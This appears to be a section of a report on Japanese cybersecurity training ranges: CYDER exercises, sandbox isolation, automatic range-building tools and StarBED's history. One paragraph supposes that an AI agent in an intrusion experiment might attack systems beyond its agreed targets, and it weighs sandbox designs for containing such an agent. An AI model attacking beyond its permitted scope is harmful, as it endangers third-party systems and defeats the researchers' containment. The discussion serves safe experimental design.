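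The 2007 sandbox was the most tightly closed, so it missed the later stages of an attack, which depend on the operator's instructions. Its isolation also depended on the experimenters' VLAN settings. DeterLab, an American security testbed, separated networks automatically based on the user's description, as 榎本, 太田 and colleagues (2012) explained in *2012年度 Deep Space One / Nerdbox Freaks Working Group 活動報告*.

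STARDUST's designers wanted a real operator, so they had to accept a real Internet connection, which they filtered to block floods of traffic and attempts to spread malware. This is close to the option that Miwa and colleagues had rejected, and their objection still applies, because a filter only stops what it can detect. In one of the trials by Hiruta and colleagues, an intruder logged into a Google account with stolen credentials. A filter designed to block floods and malware would not be expected to stop that login, even though the intruder was acting on a real outside service.

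NICT did block the other routes of attack. According to Kanaya and colleagues, an intruder who recognises the decoy still cannot attack the servers that run STARDUST, and automatic tests check that one imitation network can't reach another. These are the builders' own claims, and the paper reports no independent attempt to break out.

The Hardening organisers carried out the attacks themselves, which made them less risky. They could choose their targets and stop when they liked, so they could make an attack realistic without opening the environment to strangers. The environment still had outside connections. Teams in Okinawa reached their shops through an encrypted link and a Windows machine on StarBED, and a sponsor's cloud held parts of the environment that the attack did not reach directly. Safety depended partly on people keeping to the agreed targets.

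An AI agent in an intrusion experiment might attack systems other than the agreed targets, and unlike STARDUST's intruders, it can start inside the network. The sealed sandbox is therefore the safest of the three designs to copy, as long as everything the agent has to find or steal is inside the network.

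## How CYDER works and what is known of its effect

CYDER trainees play the IT staff of an organisation, usually one that an intruder has already entered. In the Hardening contests, by contrast, teams defend against an attack while it is happening.

### Six sessions in the autumn of 2015

In 2015, CYDER's third year, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications scheduled six two-day sessions between 26 October and 3 December. About 80 organisations sent some 200 people that fiscal year, or around 33 per session.

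Instructors and assistants helped the trainees in the exercise room, while three groups of staff worked in a separate room. One group played the attackers, another supported the exercise and the third operated the systems. The attacking group sent malware from Tokyo to the imitation network on StarBED. According to the ministry, trainees read the logs to learn how the attacker had got in and how far the damage extended, then worked out how to block similar attacks.

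The ministry opened the exercises to local authorities to reach far more people. Its target for fiscal 2016 was 500 organisations and 1,500 people at 11 places. In the version offered from September to November, municipal staff played the IT staff of a local authority. The practice network was closer to their own, with an open part and a closed part (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2016). The ministry noted that preventing leaks had become more important because the government had begun issuing national identity numbers to residents.

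### From one exercise to four courses

Local authorities also asked for something easier, so NICT added a beginners' course and moved part of the teaching online, which shortened the exercise itself. NICT explained in 2022 that people who run office systems are too busy to train for long, so it had fitted the minimum skills for an immediate response into about a day. It also began to admit companies for a fee, and in fiscal 2021 it added a more advanced course that drew on its training for the Tokyo Olympics.

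The 2026 programme has three group courses, A, B and C, and an e-learning course called Pre-CYDER. The fees in the table come from NICT's 2026 leaflet, and the recommended experience comes from the previous year's brochure (NICT, 2025).

| Course | Recommended for | Length | Fee for a local authority | Fee for a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-CYDER | New IT staff, general staff, managers | 2–3 hours (2025) | Free | 11,000 yen |
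| A | IT staff with up to two years' experience | 1 day | Free | 38,500 yen |
| B | IT staff with two years or more | 1 day | 19,250 yen | 38,500 yen |
| C | IT staff with three to four years or more | 2 days | 38,500 yen | 77,000 yen |

National bodies generally pay nothing for CYDER courses. Local authorities also paid nothing in fiscal 2024, but in 2025 NICT charged them 77,000 yen per person for course B. A town that sent two people on that course would have paid 154,000 yen in 2025 and 38,500 yen in 2026.

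Before a group course, trainees spend two to five hours on online preparation. On the day, they work in teams of up to four. They can ask to sit with colleagues to see how their own office would cooperate, or with people from other organisations to hear how others do things. Course B had two versions in 2025, one with a local authority's systems and one with those of a ministry or company.

Pre-CYDER learners watch short videos about real incidents and answer quiz questions, instead of investigating a network in a team as CYDER participants do. One of the 2026 case studies is about a lost USB stick full of personal data, and another is about an organisation that put too much trust in a network cut off from the Internet.

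NICT is also testing whether a group exercise can work online. In 2025, it offered local government staff full-day online versions of the beginner and intermediate courses. The next trial, announced in NICT's *地方公共団体向けBコース集合オンライン形式を実施!* (2026), shortens the group part of course B to half a day. Teams will meet by video call, with tutors joining their separate rooms, and each trainee will then complete practical work alone by the end of January 2027.

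NICT has scheduled eight sessions with 28 places each between 15 October and 18 November 2026, though it may change the number. It will give priority in one session to regions where it is not holding course B in person, including Hokkaido and Okinawa. NICT designed the online course to match the classroom version, but warns that connections may be unstable and that trainees may get less help.

### Do the exercises still run on StarBED?

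It is unclear whether CYDER still uses StarBED. In August 2022, NICT said it had built CYDERANGE, its software for generating exercises automatically, on StarBED's servers in Nomi and used it to create the imitation networks there. NICT's 2025 brochure and 2026 leaflet describe a virtual environment but don't name the servers it runs on. The announcement of the 2026 online trial calls the environment CYDERANGE2nd, apparently a second version of the software, and doesn't name the servers either.

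NICT has since retired StarBED's older servers, so it may have moved the exercises to the remaining ones or to machines elsewhere. CYDER is therefore good evidence of what StarBED could support up to 2022, but weaker evidence of what it can support now.

NICT gives each team its own copy of the exercise network. In fiscal 2021, 2,454 people attended group sessions in teams of at most four, so NICT must have supplied a team network at least 614 times that year, either by building a new copy or by resetting an old one. Repeated AI intrusion experiments would also need networks to be copied routinely, though each CYDER copy only had to last for a course of one or two days.

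### A day in Saida City

Trainees in course A often play employees of Saida City, an imaginary municipality whose name echoes the Japanese pronunciation of CYDER. In 2020 one instructor and four tutors ran each session. In 2021 a session had about 24 people on average, or six full teams. The version NICT outlined in 2022 had nine tasks. Teams did some of them on the machines, presumably those on logs, disks and malware, and discussed the others.

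The day begins with a report of a problem. In NICT's sample task, the company that monitors the city's network has detected traffic to a command server abroad, which an attacker can use to control infected PCs. The company gives the team the server's address. The team confirms the facts, then starts triage, working out how serious the incident is and what to deal with first.

The trainees have to search tens of thousands of log lines for the PC that contacted the server. They need the PC's network address, the time of the contact and the destination.

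This search can take several steps. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *実践的サイバー防御演習「CYDER」（2024年度の開催予定）* shows a network whose firewall appears to log only the traffic it blocks, so a successful connection would not appear in its log. Web traffic from the office PCs goes through a proxy, a server that fetches pages for them, so the proxy's log is a better place to look. But the PCs only hold their addresses temporarily. If the proxy log shows that address 10.1.3.27 contacted the command server at 10:42, the team still has to look up which PC held that address then, because another PC may have it by the afternoon. A team that skipped this step might disconnect a healthy PC and leave the infected one running.

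Next, the team questions the people involved. In another example, from NICT's 2025 brochure, a message on an employee's screen demands a ransom for the city's data. The team asks the employee what might have triggered the message and asks other staff whether they have seen it. Their answers help the team estimate how many machines to isolate. The team then puts the facts in order and agrees on a plan.

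Two tasks deal with evidence. Trainees examine a disk image, an exact copy of an infected PC's disk that they can search for traces without altering the original, and they investigate what the malware does. CYDER's courses are too short to train a clerk as a malware analyst, but the clerk learns what evidence an analyst needs and which actions would destroy it. For example, reinstalling Windows to get a colleague working again may wipe the only record of how the attacker got in.

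Outside companies play a part throughout. In its 2024 outline, the ministry assumes that the organisation will have their support, and the network diagram marks which machines a fictional contractor maintains and which a monitoring centre watches. Trainees therefore have to work out whom to ask about what happened on a particular server. In the ransomware example, the team contacts specialists and the police and follows their advice in isolating the network. NICT lists reading a contractor's report among the skills that course A teaches. In a town with one IT employee, that skill may be more useful than malware analysis.

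The last three tasks cover stopping the attack and informing people about it, restoring the systems and writing a report, and preventing a repeat. The team puts its actions in chronological order and decides what to tell the people affected and the authorities. Several teams present their conclusions, and the others question them. NICT's photographs of the 2019 exercises also show a test.

### What the script fixes

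NICT's staff script the attack, its traces, the reports that reach the team and the order of the tasks. The trainees decide how to search, which machines to isolate, whom to call and what to write. Each team has its own network, so it can also try drastic settings changes that would be too risky at work.

In NICT's 2020 newsletter *No more waiting. Security Human Resource Development*, two of the centre's staff explained how they write a scenario. They start with a kind of attack they expect to be common that year and build a story around it, adding what they want trainees to learn. The story follows the four-part structure of classical Japanese narrative: introduction, development, twist and conclusion. The writers keep a stock of story parts they can recombine, and the introduction changes most from year to year.

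By 2024, NICT had used 23 scenarios, including two for Pre-CYDER. They cover infected email attachments, tampered websites, stolen cloud passwords, contractors' mistakes and ransomware. NICT has reused some for several years. Course A, for example, had the same scenario about an infected email attachment in 2021, 2022 and 2023. NICT recommends attending every year, so a trainee who did so and stayed in course A would have met the same incident three times.

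NICT describes a fixed sequence of tasks, and its description does not suggest an attacker who changes plans when a team closes a route. All the teams have to finish on the same day, so the tutors cannot let one investigate the wrong PC until evening. A real intruder might notice the team's search and delete the logs. Trainees learn a sound procedure but get little practice against an opponent who responds to it.

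### Cyber Colosseo: trainees who attack

Trainees faced such an opponent in Cyber Colosseo, NICT's training for the Tokyo 2020 Olympic and Paralympic Games. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications started the programme in fiscal 2016 for staff of the organising committee and its contractors, and NICT took it over in April 2017. The easier exercises resembled CYDER's, but trainees in several of the harder ones attacked as well as defended.

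According to NICT's timetable for a two-day exercise in 2018, trainees spent the first day hearing lectures on incident response and practising attackers' methods. On the second day, they analysed data in the morning and split into teams that attacked each other in the afternoon. Each team had four to eight members, some attacking and some defending, and a network that imitated its own organisation's. The defenders could cut connections or repair the weaknesses that the other team was trying to exploit. In a different course, staff and instructors attacked while all the trainees defended an imitation of the organising committee's systems.

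The organisers thought that people defend better once they know what attacking is like. NICT said in 2020 that a real attack takes a lot of simple work and patience, unlike in films, where intruders get deep into a system within moments. A trainee who has spent an afternoon looking for a way into another team's server has a better idea of how long an attack takes and what traces it might leave in the logs.

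Cyber Colosseo was the part of NICT's training most like an AI intrusion experiment, because the attacking trainees chose their own moves and the network had to respond to them. But they attacked for only an afternoon, with tools they had just learned, so the exercise provides little evidence of how well the network would withstand a skilled attacker working for days.

The programme held 128 sessions over four years and recorded about 2,300 attendances. About 1,700 were at supplementary classes, on subjects from privacy law to malware analysis, and about 570 were at the exercises. NICT said it had met its target of training 220 security staff, but it did not report how they performed during the Games.

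CYDER later used some of this approach. In course C's first scenario, which NICT used from 2021 to 2023, trainees tried attack tools on a vulnerable website, analysed the attack and discussed how to defend the site. The scenario that replaced it in 2024 deals with ransomware that enters through an organisation's remote-access equipment.

### Training for Expo 2025 and for ASEAN

Osaka's prefectural and city governments asked NICT for similar help with Expo 2025, the city's world exposition. *"CIDLE" Cyber Incident Defense Learning for Expo 2025 Osaka, Kansai, Japan* (Abe and Hanada, 2025) describes the resulting courses, which NICT held in fiscal 2023 and 2024. CIDLE combined e-learning adapted from CYDER with group courses of one or two days. In the more advanced classes, trainees analysed logs and malware and looked at incidents from the attacker's side. They used a web platform from security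 competitions that marked their answers automatically and ranked them.

More than 600 people took part. NICT offered one of the online courses, two to three hours long, to all staff of the association that organised the Expo, so the total includes people who did no group exercise. In the questionnaire after the group courses, over 90% of respondents said their knowledge or skills had improved.

Some trainees found the online material too easy and others found it too hard. One asked for quizzes along the way because people who spread the course over several days forgot the earlier parts. Participants in the group courses wanted content closer to the association's circumstances and e-learning so they could revise afterwards.

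NICT has also taken CYDER abroad. From 2 to 6 February 2026, 20 cybersecurity professionals from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) attended a course in Bangkok that combined CYDER with network traffic analysis. The ASEAN-Japan Cybersecurity Capacity Building Centre (AJCCBC) hosted the course. AJCCBC (2026) credited NICT with a key role in developing the centre's core courses and said that the trainees had improved their technical abilities, but gave no test results.

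### How many people have attended

CYDER's attendance has grown enormously since 2015, but much of the recent growth comes from counting e-learning.

| Fiscal year | Group exercises | Online courses |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 200 | – |
| 2016 | target of 1,500 | – |
| 2017 | 3,009 | – |
| 2018 | 2,666 | – |
| 2019 | 3,090 | – |
| 2020 | 2,648 | – |
| 2021 | 2,454 | 641 |
| 2023 | 3,742 | 1,963 |
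| 2025 | over 8,200 together with Pre-CYDER | included in the total |

For 2022, NICT gave only a round figure of 3,000 a year. NICT's *実践的サイバー防御演習「CYDER」2023年度結果と2024年度の実施予定について* reports that 3,742 people completed a course in 2023, against a target of 3,000. NICT called this a record.

The number of group sessions has hardly changed. The ministry counted 100 in fiscal 2017, 107 in 2018 and 105 in 2019. NICT held 105 in 2021 and 106 in 2023, and planned 100 for 2024. In the 2026 slides that gave the total of 8,200, NICT still reported about 100 group sessions a year. If the group sessions had drawn as many people in 2025 as in the record year, about 4,500 of the 8,200 would have taken only Pre-CYDER.

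Those learners are not all IT staff. According to NICT, a growing number of local authorities use Pre-CYDER to train general employees. This may well be worthwhile, since an infection often starts when an ordinary employee opens an attachment. But in the total, a clerk who has watched two hours of videos counts the same as an administrator who has spent a day tracing an infection.

The figure of 11,019 attendees in the 2020 newsletter is probably a mistake. The centre's director gave it as the attendance for "last year", but it is more than three times the official count for fiscal 2019. Attendance from 2017 to 2019 adds up to 8,765, so 11,019 looks like a running total that includes the earlier years.

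### The authorities that stay away

Total attendance also doesn't show which organisations take part. It can rise because a large city sends ten people every year, even if a village with one IT employee never sends anyone. The government's cybersecurity plan for 2021 therefore called for an attendance plan in each prefecture and for online exercises that remote authorities could join. By 2022 NICT was also planning to hold the exercise in places whose staff could not travel, and to link several venues for a single session.

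NICT reported that at least about 90% of national bodies attended group exercises in fiscal 2023. By NICT's main measure, the number of local authorities that had not taken part fell by about 40% in a year, and roughly a quarter of those remaining took an online course.

The public version of NICT's results omits the number of authorities behind these percentages and does not define the main measure. A fall of 40% could mean a drop from 1,000 authorities to 600, or from 50 to 30. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications repeated the percentages in slides dated 24 April 2024 and withheld the same details. The percentages come from the programme's operator and its parent ministry, not an auditor. They suggest that more local authorities are taking part, but do not show how many remain untrained.

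### Does the training work?

Head counts are weak evidence of skill, so the closest thing to an answer comes from questionnaires and trainees' comments.

The most detailed questionnaire comes from RPCI, a related NICT course for holders of Japan's national security qualification. In fiscal 2021, 21% of respondents said their knowledge or skills had improved greatly, and 74% said they had improved. All were satisfied or very satisfied, and 98% said they had understood the material, though 60% found the pace rather fast or very fast. CIDLE's result was similar, although its trainees included people with much less training. Questions that nearly everyone answers the same way cannot be used to distinguish a very good course from an adequate one.

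The 90% figure is not enough to confirm CIDLE's effectiveness, although Abe and Hanada concluded that it did. They did not report how many people answered, and trainees who have just spent a day with helpful tutors may feel more capable than they are. Trainees can also learn a lot about Saida City's logs and still not know where their own office keeps its logs.

The comments are more specific. In NICT's brochure, one trainee who used to leave security to a contractor says they can now discuss it with the contractor as an equal. Another, the only IT employee in their office, says they attend every year. NICT also reported that people had used what they learned in real incidents, or had revised their security policies and arrangements with contractors. These benefits are plausible and the right ones to look for, but NICT chose which comments to publish and gave too little detail about the incidents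 for others to judge what difference the training made.

None of these accounts compares trained staff with untrained staff or examines how trainees acted in a later incident. Simply comparing authorities that attended with those that did not would also be misleading. Those that attend may already have more staff and better equipment, so they might handle an incident better even if the course taught them nothing.

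NICT could avoid this problem by, for example, inviting 100 authorities that had never attended, choosing 50 at random to take course A first, and giving all 100 the same unfamiliar incident six months later. It could measure how long each took to find the infected PC, whether staff preserved the evidence and how accurately they reported what had leaked. The other 50 would then take the course, so nobody would miss out. The trial would still measure performance in an exercise rather than a real attack, but it would show whether the skills last and carry over to a new network.

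NICT has some of the means to do this. In 2022, it said its exercise software recorded detailed data on trainees, from which it could measure the effect of training precisely, but it presented no such measurements with the claim.

NICT also argues that people should retake CYDER regularly because they forget what they learned. The 2025 brochure opens with a comic strip about a Saida City official who feels ready for an attack because he has taken the course. When a colleague reports a strange email, he cannot remember what to do first, and then recalls that he trained about three years ago. Testing participants on the same kind of task one, two and three years after the course would show how often they need to retake it.

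## Software that builds exercises automatically

Suppose a team in the Saida City exercise finds that a PC contacted the attacker's server at 10:42. The city's address records must show which PC it was, that PC's disk must contain the malware, and the mail server must have delivered the infected message earlier that morning. If the builders set the message's arrival at 11:00, a careful team will notice that the PC was infected before the message arrived, and may waste an hour on a false lead.

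An exercise needs machines, accounts, documents, traffic and traces of the attack that all fit one story, and each team needs its own copy. According to NICT's annual report for fiscal 2017, organisers usually rewrote the scenario and rebuilt the network by hand whenever they changed an exercise, which took a lot of time, labour and money, though the report gives no figures. Beuran, Tang and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Integrated Framework for Hands-on Cybersecurity Training* that, of the Japanese programmes they had surveyed, only the Hardening contests consistently built the network automatically. Experts still made the security content for those contests by hand.

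### Alfons: machines assembled from blocks

Most computers in an imitation office run one of a few operating systems, and one clerk's PC differs from the next mainly in its settings and documents. NICT's engineers in Ishikawa used this similarity when they wrote the software that NICT named Alfons in fiscal 2014. *Alfons* (2016), by Yasuda, Miura and colleagues, describes it as a building-block system for imitation networks.

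The large blocks are disk images, each with an operating system and usually a main program such as a web server. The small blocks are groups of files, such as a mailbox or a server's settings. To make the town hall's name server, Alfons copies a disk image that already contains name-server software, inserts the list of the town hall's machines, and gives the copy its own address and name. Engineers still install the programs in the disk images by hand because an installer changes many files that depend on one another, whereas a settings file or document can replace an existing one.

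Alfons inserts the files before the new machine first starts, by opening the copied disk as if it were a folder and writing to it directly. General-purpose set-up tools often log in to a running machine or leave a management program on it, so a trainee who later searches that machine for an intruder would also find traces of the set-up. Writing directly to the disk also lets engineers place malware on it without any risk that it runs too early.

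The same disk image can become a physical or a virtual machine, which helps with malware that does not run on virtual ones. Alfons used SpringOS, StarBED's control software at the time, to switch servers on and set up VLANs. It saved each finished network in a file that also recorded which server had which role. To rebuild the network on other servers a year later, a user changed the server numbers in the file and ran it again.

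The engineers designed Alfons as part of a larger system, Avalon, which was meant to keep the story consistent. An Avalon scenario is a single timeline of what the people in the office do. Software turns the events before the exercise starts into logs, settings and documents, which Alfons inserts. Once it starts, other software imitates the users. If the exercise starts at nine on Tuesday, a message that a clerk received on Monday is already in her mailbox, and at ten the software visits a web page on her PC. Both events come from the same timeline, so they are unlikely to contradict each other. The design doesn't show how lifelike the resulting offices were.

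The evidence that Alfons saved labour is better. The Hardening organisers first used it in June 2015, when the contest had more than twice as many machines as any previous one, yet the number of staff who built the environment hardly changed. An earlier version had prepared the malware courses for graduate students, in which pairs identified the malware on their machine and traced the infection to its source. STARDUST, which also relied on Alfons, could build a company-sized network within several hours, according to Jingu, Takano and colleagues.

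### CYDERANGE: what NICT announced and what it has documented

Alfons builds a network that someone has already planned. In its March 2018 announcement of CYDERANGE, NICT said the new software would also plan the exercise. It would start from a trainee's profile, such as their skill level and industry, and use recent incidents to generate the background story, tasks, model answers and network specification. It would then build the network from that specification.

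CYDERANGE also records what trainees do, using a program on the exercise machines that logs keystrokes, mouse movements and the use of windows. The program stores them in the format of the Experience API, an international standard for training records that NICT said flight simulators also use. Each record lists who did what to which object, for example that trainee 12 opened the proxy log. Registration links a person's records from different years, so NICT could in principle compare how someone searched a log in 2018 and in 2021.

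In its announcement, NICT called CYDERANGE the world's first system of its kind but did not compare it with any other. The Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST), the university near StarBED, had released a tool in May 2017 that automatically built exercise networks and loaded the matching questions. At most, CYDERANGE could have been the first system with its combination of functions, especially the tailoring of scenarios to trainees.

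The building function is the best documented. According to NICT's annual report for fiscal 2018, the centre used CYDERANGE for a new CYDER course for infrastructure operators, with separate versions for finance, transport, medicine, education and research, and other organisations. NICT reported in a 2024 research article that the exercise network has more than 100 virtual machines for each team of four, so a session with six teams would need over 600. In the same article, NICT described CYDERANGE as running on StarBED, as it had in a 2022 statement.

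Much less is known about the scenario generator. In 2020, two years after the launch, staff still wrote the stories, and NICT has reused some scenarios for years. The generator may recombine parts that people have written, or NICT may have used it mainly for the industry versions. In either case, it would not be creating a new scenario for each trainee.

NICT has repeatedly delayed its software for measuring precisely what trainees have learned. In 2018 it expected to begin using the software, which would apply machine learning to exercise records, in fiscal 2019 at the earliest. A year later it had postponed this to fiscal 2020 or later and had begun studying the activity logs of more than 3,000 trainees. In 2024 it was still studying whether mouse and keyboard records show how well someone knows a tool. Even if they do, they would measure only part of incident handling, because a trainee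 can use a tool quickly and confidently while examining the wrong log.

### A three-machine range, step by step

NICT has published little about how CYDERANGE works, but JAIST's tools do a similar job and are open source. CyTrONE manages the training session, and its component CyRIS builds the network. *On Automatic Cyber Range Instantiation for Facilitating Security Training* (Pham, 2017) explains how CyRIS works and reports testing it on StarBED.

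An instructor describes the range in YAML, a text format that uses indented lists. The description below is for a small part of the imaginary town hall, simplified from the format that CyRIS uses:

```yaml
host_settings:
  - id: host_1
    mgmt_addr: 172.16.1.2
guest_settings:
  - id: desktop
    tasks:
      - add_account: clerk
      - install_package: wireshark
      - emulate_attack: ssh_attack on clerk, 200 attempts
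  - id: fileserver
    tasks:
      - copy_content: residents.csv
  - id: firewall
clone_settings:
  range_id: 101
  instance_number: 6
  entry_point: desktop
  networks:
    office: desktop, firewall
    servers: fileserver, firewall
  forwarding_rules:
    - office to servers, port 445
```

The top part identifies the physical server, the middle part lists the machines and what to put on them, and the bottom part specifies six copies and describes the wiring. The firewall connects to both networks and passes only file-sharing traffic, on port 445, from the office to the servers.

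CyRIS starts virtual machines from three disk images that someone has prepared, and sets each machine's name and access keys. Then it carries out the tasks. On the desktop, it creates the clerk's account and installs Wireshark, a program for examining network traffic. On the file server, it copies in the list of residents.

CyRIS plants the traces by actually attacking the desktop. It tries to log in as the clerk 200 times with different passwords, and the operating system records the failures. Pham argued that this is better than copying in a log made earlier, as an instructor using Alfons would have to do. On CentOS 7, the Linux version CyRIS used, failed logins appear both in a text log and in the output of the *lastb* command. If an instructor copied in only the text log, the attack would be missing from the *lastb* output, and the log's dates would be too old by the next course.

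CyRIS can plant other traces too. It can record the traffic of a password-guessing or flood attack and mix in a low, medium or high amount of ordinary traffic to make the attack harder to find. It can also start a harmless program that has the name of known malware and either uses a set share of the processor or listens on a network port.

CyRIS then makes the copies. If the range will run on several physical servers, it sends the prepared images to all of them at the same time. In the example, it starts six copies of each of the three machines, 18 in total, on one server. It derives their addresses from the range's number by fixed rules, so the instructor doesn't have to type them or risk giving two machines the same address. It connects the machines through virtual switches that don't connect to anything outside the physical server, and sets the firewall's forwarding rule. One team's copies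 aren't connected to another's, so teams can't look at each other's machines.

This form of isolation is simple, but it appears to require each copy of the range to fit on one physical server. Three machines fit easily, but a CYDER team's network of more than 100 would need a very large server or another way to connect the machines.

To hand over the copies, CyRIS opens an encrypted tunnel to each one, generates a random account and password for it, and emails the details to the instructor. CyTrONE checks the set-up logs for errors and loads the questions into Moodle, an e-learning system. One question might be which account the intruder tried to enter, with "clerk" as the stored answer. Moodle can mark that automatically, but it can't judge how well a team cooperated or whether a mayor would understand its report. CYDER's tutors discuss both with trainees.

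### Minutes to build, days to write

Beuran and colleagues measured the set-up on 30 StarBED servers, each with eight processor cores and 72 GB of memory. They used two kinds of range, a single desktop and a desktop with a web server. Pham also built four copies of a five-machine office network and compared the time this took with NICT's published figure for Alfons.

| Tool | Ranges | Machines in total | Physical servers | Set-up time |
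|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyRIS | 100 with one machine | 100 | 5 | under 10 minutes |
| CyRIS | 100 with two machines | 200 | 10 | under 15 minutes |
| CyRIS | 600 with one machine | 600 | 30 | under 15 minutes |
| CyRIS | 300 with two machines | 600 | 30 | about 22 minutes |
| CyRIS | 4 with five machines | 20 | 4 | 13 minutes |
| Alfons | 4 with five machines | 20 | 4 | 108 minutes |

Preparing the machines and installing the content took only about four minutes for the one-machine range and six for the two-machine range, however many copies the team wanted, because CyRIS does this work once. Copying disk images from one server to all the others took most of the remaining time. With 20 virtual machines on a single server, no copying was needed and the cloning stage took about a minute. Spreading the same 20 over ten servers raised this to between four and six minutes. The time rose steeply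 as the number of servers grew because the transfers shared the network. Beuran and colleagues proposed letting each server prepare its own machines, but every server would then need access to the software repositories, which could weaken the isolation.

CyRIS looks eight times faster than Alfons in the table, but the comparison is unreliable, as Pham partly acknowledged. He did not know what NICT had installed on its machines, and suspected that the Alfons time included making the disk images from scratch, which CyRIS leaves out. Alfons also had to wait for physical switches to set up VLANs, while CyRIS created virtual switches inside the servers. Alfons had apparently built the servers one after another, since Pham noticed that its total time equalled the sum of their individual times. If the four servers had taken equal time and Alfons had built them in parallel, it would have finished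 in about 27 minutes, roughly twice as long as CyRIS took.

The times show that one person with a description file can produce hundreds of ranges in less than half an hour and replace them between classes. The time to prepare the machines also varied little, with a standard deviation of less than two seconds over repeated runs.

Instructors still have to write the exercises. Beuran and colleagues estimated that an instructor needs a couple of hours to vary an existing question and up to a day to create an original one with its machines. At that rate, a new exercise with nine tasks, like the one in CYDER's course A, could take nearly two working weeks to write and 20 minutes to build. Installing CyTrONE took several hours. Four students from a technical college all built ranges with it during an internship in 2017, although they had trouble configuring the web servers inside. This suggests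 that beginners can use the tool, but the group was very small and worked at the laboratory that had developed it.

The measurements also involved far simpler networks than a working office has. Like StarBED's earlier installation times, they do not show how realistic the resulting networks are. In 2017 CyRIS could not install content on Windows at all, so it could not convincingly reproduce the networks of most town halls.

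### Traces without an attacker

A trainee in the three-machine range can find out which account the intruder tried to enter and when. But the attack ended before the trainee logged in, and all 200 guesses may have failed. The description includes no flaw that would let an attacker reach the file server. An instructor could add a log showing that someone had stolen the list of residents, and trainees could investigate the theft even if nobody could commit it on that network.

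Planted traces are often good enough for CYDER, because administrators need to learn to follow evidence and a planted trace can be identical to a real one. An attacker, however, would quickly discover the difference. If the log shows a break-in through a flaw in the web server, but the builder installed a patched version, the attacker would get no further than the login page.

CyTrONE can test whether an attack works. A trainee picks a publicly catalogued vulnerability, and CyTrONE builds a range that contains it. The trainee then requests an attack, which CyTrONE launches through Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits. After studying the damage, the trainee tries to repair the machine and requests the same attack again. If it fails, the repair has worked. The success of the first attack also confirms that the range contains the vulnerability.

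This covers a single step, but an intrusion from a clerk's PC to a database might take six, each depending on a password, a permission or a network route that the builder has to set up correctly. If each step independently had a 95% chance of working, all six would work in only about 74% of designs. The builder can check for this by carrying out a known attack from beginning to end before handing the range over. Because CyRIS copies its disk images, the builder would learn a lot about the other copies by testing one, but would still need to check the addresses and connections of each.

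### Many routes to the same milestone

Reusing a tested scenario takes little work, but trainees can overhear answers from other teams in the room or find solutions that former participants posted online. The WIDE Project reported in 2019 that its members had updated JAIST's tools so that the correct answers differ from one range to another. For example, a question can ask for an address that the software assigns only when it builds the range. Trainees then can't copy an answer from another range, although they can still copy the method for finding it.

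Nakata and Otsuka, in *CyExec* (2021), proposed varying the attack itself. They treat a scenario as a series of milestones, such as the attacker getting malware onto a PC and then gaining administrator rights. Several methods can lead to each milestone. For example, the malware might arrive by email or from a website. The scenario writer draws the milestones as points and the methods as arrows between them. The arrows only lead forwards, so the drawing is a directed acyclic graph. Each path through it is a different scenario with the same learning objectives.

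The number of scenarios grows much faster than the number of methods the exercise author has to prepare. With *n* stages and *k* interchangeable methods at each, the author prepares *k* × *n* methods and obtains *k*ⁿ scenarios. For example, five stages with three methods each need 15 methods and give 243 scenarios. This works only if the methods at each stage are interchangeable. If an exploit leaves the attacker with fewer rights than its alternatives do, the next stage may fail in scenarios that use it.

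Nakata and Otsuka tested two stages with two methods each, and all four scenarios ran. Their system uses containers, which share the core of one operating system and so need less memory and disk space than virtual machines. They compared it with SecGen, an existing tool that creates random vulnerable virtual machines. After the first run, their system took less than a tenth of SecGen's build time and storage. Its memory use was a third of SecGen's according to the paper's abstract, and less than half according to the results section.

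The pandemic prevented the pair from trying the exercises with students, so the claimed benefit for learning remains untested. Variation could also make results harder to compare. Two methods may reach the same milestone but leave very different evidence, and a team searching for an infected email among thousands may have a harder task than a team looking for one suspicious download.

Someone still has to write and check every method. In *Generating cyber range scenarios using an autonomous cyber reasoning system* (2023), Nakata, Yoneda and Otsuka pointed out that existing automation handled only a few known vulnerabilities and attack methods. They turned to software that reasons about attacks by itself as a possible source of new scenarios.

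### Scenarios written by language models

Language models could do much of the writing. *ARCeR* (2025) presents a system that builds a range from a description in ordinary language. If an instructor asks for a small office with a mail server behind a firewall, a language model looks up the relevant documentation, writes the configuration file and deploys the range. The system can work with several range platforms, so instructors don't have to learn each one's format.

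A model can easily write a configuration file that looks right but doesn't work. It might include a firewall rule for a network that doesn't exist, or require a version of a program that is no longer available. *AgentCyTE* (2025) describes software that runs the configuration in a network emulator and returns any errors to the model, which corrects the file and tries again.

*ScenarioForge* (2026) goes further by restricting the model to machines, services and flaws that the range can deploy. The software then builds the scenario and checks it while it runs. A leading model completed at most 41 of 50 builds without this framework, even with extra help. Results were better with the framework, and a relatively small open model did as well as the leading one. The list of usable parts and the checks therefore seem to matter more for reliable building than the strength of the model, at least on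 these tasks.

A scenario that runs may still be a poor exercise. If the mail server fails to start, the model can get an error message, but it gets no comparable feedback when trainees would spot the infected PC in two minutes because it is the only one in the office with any emails on it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists as an open problem how to confirm that generated ranges reflect current threats and teach what they are meant to.

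## Who may use StarBED and how it has been kept going

A team needs a contract with NICT and a place in its schedule before it can build a practice network on StarBED, even though software can build one in minutes. A long series of experiments also depends on how long NICT will keep the servers running.

### A new project every five years

StarBED has been publicly run since NICT's predecessor opened it in 2002. NICT runs it as a series of projects, each with its own research subject. The second project began in 2006, and the third, fourth and fifth began on 1 April in 2011, 2016 and 2021. The fourth and fifth matched NICT's planning periods, fiscal 2016–2020 and 2021–2025.

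StarBED's research subjects changed from one project to the next, but its servers remained ordinary PCs. This probably helped it survive, because NICT could take up a new subject without rebuilding the facility. In a reorganisation, NICT closed the research centre that housed StarBED on 31 March 2011 and opened a StarBED technology centre the next day.

The dates in NICT's history of the testbed show how long each group of servers lasted:

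| Server groups | In service | Years |
|---|---|---|
| A–E | April 2002–April 2011 | 9 |
| F | April 2006–April 2016 | 10 |
| G | April 2007–April 2016 | 9 |
| H | April 2009–April 2019 | 10 |
| I, J | April 2011–April 2019 | 8 |
| K, L | April 2011–April 2020 | 9 |
| N | April 2014–July 2021 | 7 |
| O | October 2014–April 2018 | 3.5 |
| P | April 2018–April 2023 | 5 |
| W, X | April 2023– | still in service |

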